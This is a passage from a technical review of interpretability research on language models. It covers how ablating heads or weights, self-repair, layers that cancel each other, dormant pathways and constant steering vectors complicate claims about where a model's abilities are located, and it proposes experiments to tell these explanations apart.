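A component's role can also depend on the format of the test. In the two smallest Llama models, removing a single head reduced accuracy on MMLU and on a test of hazardous knowledge to about chance, while average performance on three other tests hardly changed. Both affected tests use multiple-choice questions about specialised knowledge, and Bair and colleagues suspect that the head handles this kind of question rather than the knowledge itself.

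Individual weights can be necessary too. In *Structurally Different, Functionally Persistent*, Kum, Kim and colleagues (2026) multiplied each weight by the gradient of the loss on computer code and ranked the weights by the absolute value of the product. They set the top 0.5% to zero, except for weights that were also in the top 0.5% for ordinary text. As a control, they zeroed the same number of other weights of similar size from the same matrices. HumanEval is a set of 164 Python problems, and the code used for the ranking contained no Python.

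| Model | Test | Intact | Code weights removed | Control weights removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | HumanEval (%) | 62.8 | 0.0 | 59.8 |
| | GSM8K (%) | 81.5 | 18.0 | 74.5 |
| | Perplexity | 8.29 | 15.25 | 9.43 |
| Mistral-7B | HumanEval (%) | 38.4 | 0.0 | 32.3 |
| | GSM8K (%) | 54.0 | 32.0 | 39.0 |
| | Perplexity | 6.26 | 7.84 | 6.57 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | HumanEval (%) | 48.8 | 0.0 | 47.0 |
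| | GSM8K (%) | 68.5 | 55.5 | 63.5 |
| | Perplexity | 13.28 | 21.47 | 14.94 |

The choice of weights clearly matters, but the removed weights are not used only for code. Llama-3.1-8B also lost most of its mathematical ability, and its perplexity on ordinary text nearly doubled. General damage does not fully explain the collapse in coding, though, because when Kum and colleagues removed only the top 0.1%, perplexity rose slightly more, to 15.48, yet the model still solved 28.7% of the problems. A score of zero is also ambiguous, because a program can fail from a misreading of the problem or from bad indentation alone.

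The ranking ignores the sign of the product, so it doesn't separate weights that help with code from weights that hinder it. Jain and colleagues kept the sign when choosing which neurons to delete from their letter-counting models, which let them look for harmful neurons.

Kum and colleagues then compressed the models or fine-tuned them with LoRA, and ranked the weights again. The new ranking picked a substantially different set, but removing the original set still destroyed or nearly destroyed coding in almost every case. Most of the effect usually came from the weights in both sets. Many of the weights in only one set were probably close to the cut-off, so a list like this should not be read as a precise map of where coding happens.

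### How the rest of the model responds to a removal

Inferring where an ability lies from an ablation is easiest when the other components behave as before, but often they do not. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied this in a seven-billion-weight version of DeepMind's Chinchilla model, using CounterFact prompts that it completes correctly. They measured how much each layer directly added to the logit of the model's preferred answer, then replaced one attention layer's output with its output on unrelated prompts. For most layers and prompts, the logit fell by less than the layer had added, though one would expect it to fall by at least that much.

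In one example, replacing the output of attention layer 18 caused attention layer 20 to add more to the answer's logit. Some late feed-forward blocks, which normally lower the logit of the leading answer, also lowered it less. Researchers call this compensation self-repair. McGrath and colleagues note that the model was trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random parts during training, so it had not been trained with components missing.

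Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect for single heads on ordinary text. They define

self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct contribution

If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up the other 0.3, which is called self-repair. The amount of self-repair varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the correct token's logit rose after the removal of a head that had directly supported it. A removal can therefore help even when the removed head was pushing towards the right answer. Determining whether it was requires measuring the head's direct contribution in the intact model.

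Part of the repair needs no other head or feed-forward block at all. Before the unembedding, the model divides the residual stream by a number S that is proportional to its length. Removing a head usually makes the stream shorter, so the new divisor S′ is smaller and everything that remains counts for more:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct contribution

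Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, the head contributes 0.2 to it, and S/S′ is 1.02. Removing the head then changes the logit by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.2, a rise of about 0.1, even though the head supported the token. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling makes up for roughly 30% of a head's direct contribution, but they treat this as a rough guide. They examined one head in Pythia-160M on the tokens it supported most strongly. Zeroing the head shortened the stream every time, and replacing its output with output from unrelated text shortened it in 91% of cases.

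This final rescaling multiplies all the logits by the same factor, so it makes the model more confident without changing which token ranks highest. It could explain a lower loss after a removal, but not a gain in accuracy on questions with one-token answers. The rescaling steps in earlier layers are different because they change what later heads and feed-forward blocks receive.

Layers also often oppose each other in intact models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, these additions pointed in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine of about −0.2, where −1 means exactly opposite and 0 means at right angles. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show this pattern. In OLMo 7B, it was absent early in training and developed later.

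To test whether each layer really responds to the one before, they scaled the earlier layer's contribution up and down. When they doubled it, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed it, the next layer often added something in the same direction instead. For a small change Δ along certain directions, the next layer responds by adding λΔ, so the net change to the stream is

Δ + λΔ = (1 + λ)Δ

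Along the main directions of the earlier layer's output, λ tended to be near −1 or near 0.5. If λ is −1, the next layer cancels the change, so an ablation would show no effect even though the earlier layer contributes. If λ is 0.5, the ablation would make the contribution look 50% larger than it is.

Patrawala and colleagues suggest that one layer produces several interpretations of a token and the next discards those that do not fit the context. For part of "1,808,202", for instance, the first layer might produce "hundred", "thousand" and "million". They have not tested this directly. If it is right, removing the second layer would help whenever that layer had discarded a correct interpretation and hurt whenever it had discarded a wrong one. The layer would suppress correct interpretations on some questions only as a side effect of usually discarding wrong ones.

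### Answers by an unused route

An intervention can also produce the right answer by a route that the model does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed this in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* for experiments that overwrite one direction of an internal vector with its value from another prompt. The overwrite may activate what they call a dormant parallel pathway, which makes the model behave as if some feature of the text had changed.

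Suppose one number in a vector is 1 for French text and −1 for English text, but no later layer reads it. Later layers do read a second number, and would treat the text as French if it were 1, but it is always 0. The vector is therefore (1, 0) for French and (−1, 0) for English. If we replace the English vector's component along the diagonal (1, 1) with the French vector's component, the result is (0, 1), and the model treats the text as French. In normal use, though, the first number has no effect and the second never changes, so this result does not show that the model keeps track of the language along the diagonal.

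Removing a component also moves the stream in some direction, so it could activate a dormant pathway in the same way. The ability would still count as latent, but the removed component would not have been blocking an answer the intact model had already worked out. Makelov and colleagues do not reject such experiments altogether, and they discuss what further evidence would justify a claim about location.

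Bair and colleagues cite work by Hase and colleagues from 2023 as showing that editing the weights a behaviour has been traced to is not always the most effective way to change it. The most helpful removal may likewise be far from the computation that produces the right answer.

### One constant vector per layer

Gröger and colleagues offer an account in which no particular component has to be blocking the ability. On their view, the intact model can already do the task and needs only a push in the right direction, which is the same for every question. Their evidence comes from LoRA fine-tuning. If z(x) is the vector that a matrix receives for question x, and μ is the average of z(x) over many questions, then a LoRA update ΔW adds

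ΔW z(x) = ΔW μ + ΔW (z(x) − μ)

The first term on the right is constant, while the other depends on the question. They trained updates for 18 models on 17 tasks. Keeping only the constant term preserved, on average, 85% of the improvement in accuracy. Removing only the constant term preserved 61%, or as much as 84% with a different removal method. So either part alone can produce most of the gain.

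They also directly trained one constant vector for each layer and left the model's weights unchanged. Average accuracy rose from 62.0% to 74.6%, compared with 74.5% for LoRA. The added vectors are the same for every question, so any difference between the answers to two questions must come from the original weights.

Some of this improvement probably comes from the models learning how to answer. Two tests that ask for the topic of a text from a fixed list showed some of the largest gains, with accuracy rising from 51.1% to 98.5% and from 63.8% to 90.0%. Accuracy rose much less on school science questions, from 89.3% to 91.5%, and on medical exam questions, from 50.8% to 54.3%. We would expect this pattern if the vectors mostly taught the models which labels to use.

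A constant vector can also store new information. When models had to look up words in an arbitrary table they could not have known in advance, the constant part of LoRA preserved 64% of the gain, less than on the ordinary tasks. But vectors trained directly on such tables could hold about 200 entries. Success with a constant vector is therefore not enough to show that the model already had the ability. Questions about material left out of training help distinguish an existing ability from newly stored information. After training on 8 of a table's 26 entries, the models correctly answered 28% of questions about those entries and 0.1% of questions about the others.

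The best evidence that the vectors use what the model already has comes from another experiment, in which Gröger and colleagues tested four models on six rules for assigning one of three answers to a list of made-up words. Before any training, a simple linear probe could read the answer from the model's internal activations for rules based on the first letter or the number of words, and constant vectors learned those rules too. Both the probe and the constant vectors stayed near chance on a rule that used the remainder when the number of vowels is divided by three. A large LoRA update reached 55% and 52% on the vowel rule in two of the models, so the rule could be learned, but not with constant vectors alone.

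None of this shows where the computation takes place. It could be spread through the model or concentrated in a few components. Arithmetic could depend on the two heads that fetch the numbers and still improve when a constant vector makes the model more likely to use them.

### Telling a shift from an unblocked path

Zeroing a head could act as a constant push of this kind, because it subtracts the head's average output on every question and also removes the variation around it. If subtracting the average is what helps, the removal works much like one of Gröger and colleagues' vectors. An approximate match may be enough, but the match cannot be exact, because they prove that no change to a layer's attention weights, including deleting a head, can shift the layer's output by the same non-zero vector for every possible input.

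How close a head's average output has to be to the trained vector depends on the task. For nine behaviours, such as answering in French or repeating the input, a trained vector kept at least half its effect when Gröger and colleagues rotated it by up to 50 degrees. But in a stream of 4,096 numbers, two random directions are almost always within a few degrees of a right angle, so a head's average output is unlikely to be that close to the trained vector by accident. A search through hundreds of heads could still find one that is, and other directions may also help. The same account would explain why random noise in the weights sometimes improves a model.

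Removing the average and the variation separately would test the shift explanation. Yang and colleagues' experiment on Llama 2 provides three of the four results this test needs, all of them accuracies on MMLU with answer options labelled by Roman numerals.

| | Average kept | Average removed |
|---|---|---|
| Variation kept | 25.51 (intact) | ? |
| Variation removed | 27.87 | 32.54 (heads zeroed) |

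To get the missing result, the experimenter would leave the 32 heads on and subtract each head's average output. If the two effects add up, accuracy should be 25.51 + (32.54 − 27.87), or about 30.2%. A score near that would mean that a constant shift produces most of the gain. If the score stayed near 25.5%, the average would matter only in combination with the variation. If a head instead blocks the right answer through the part of its output that varies with the question, we would expect most of the gain in the lower left cell.

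A constant shift could still come from a suppressing head, such as one that always favours the same label. One could test whether the head matters by leaving it on and training a constant vector at the same layer, using the same questions as the search for heads. If the vector helps as much as removing the head, and removing the head as well adds nothing, the head is just one of several places where the same shift works. If removing the head still adds a clear gain on new questions, it was probably interfering in a way that a constant shift cannot correct.

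Comparing each remaining component's contribution to the logits before and after the removal would also help. In the simplest kind of blocking, as with head C, the remaining components already support the right answer before the removal, and their support stays the same. If the support appears only after the removal, later components have changed what they compute. The cause could be self-repair, a dormant pathway, a constant shift, or that the removed head had been distorting the information they receive. To separate these cases, the experimenter could restore the later components' original outputs one at a time and see which ones affect the correct answer.
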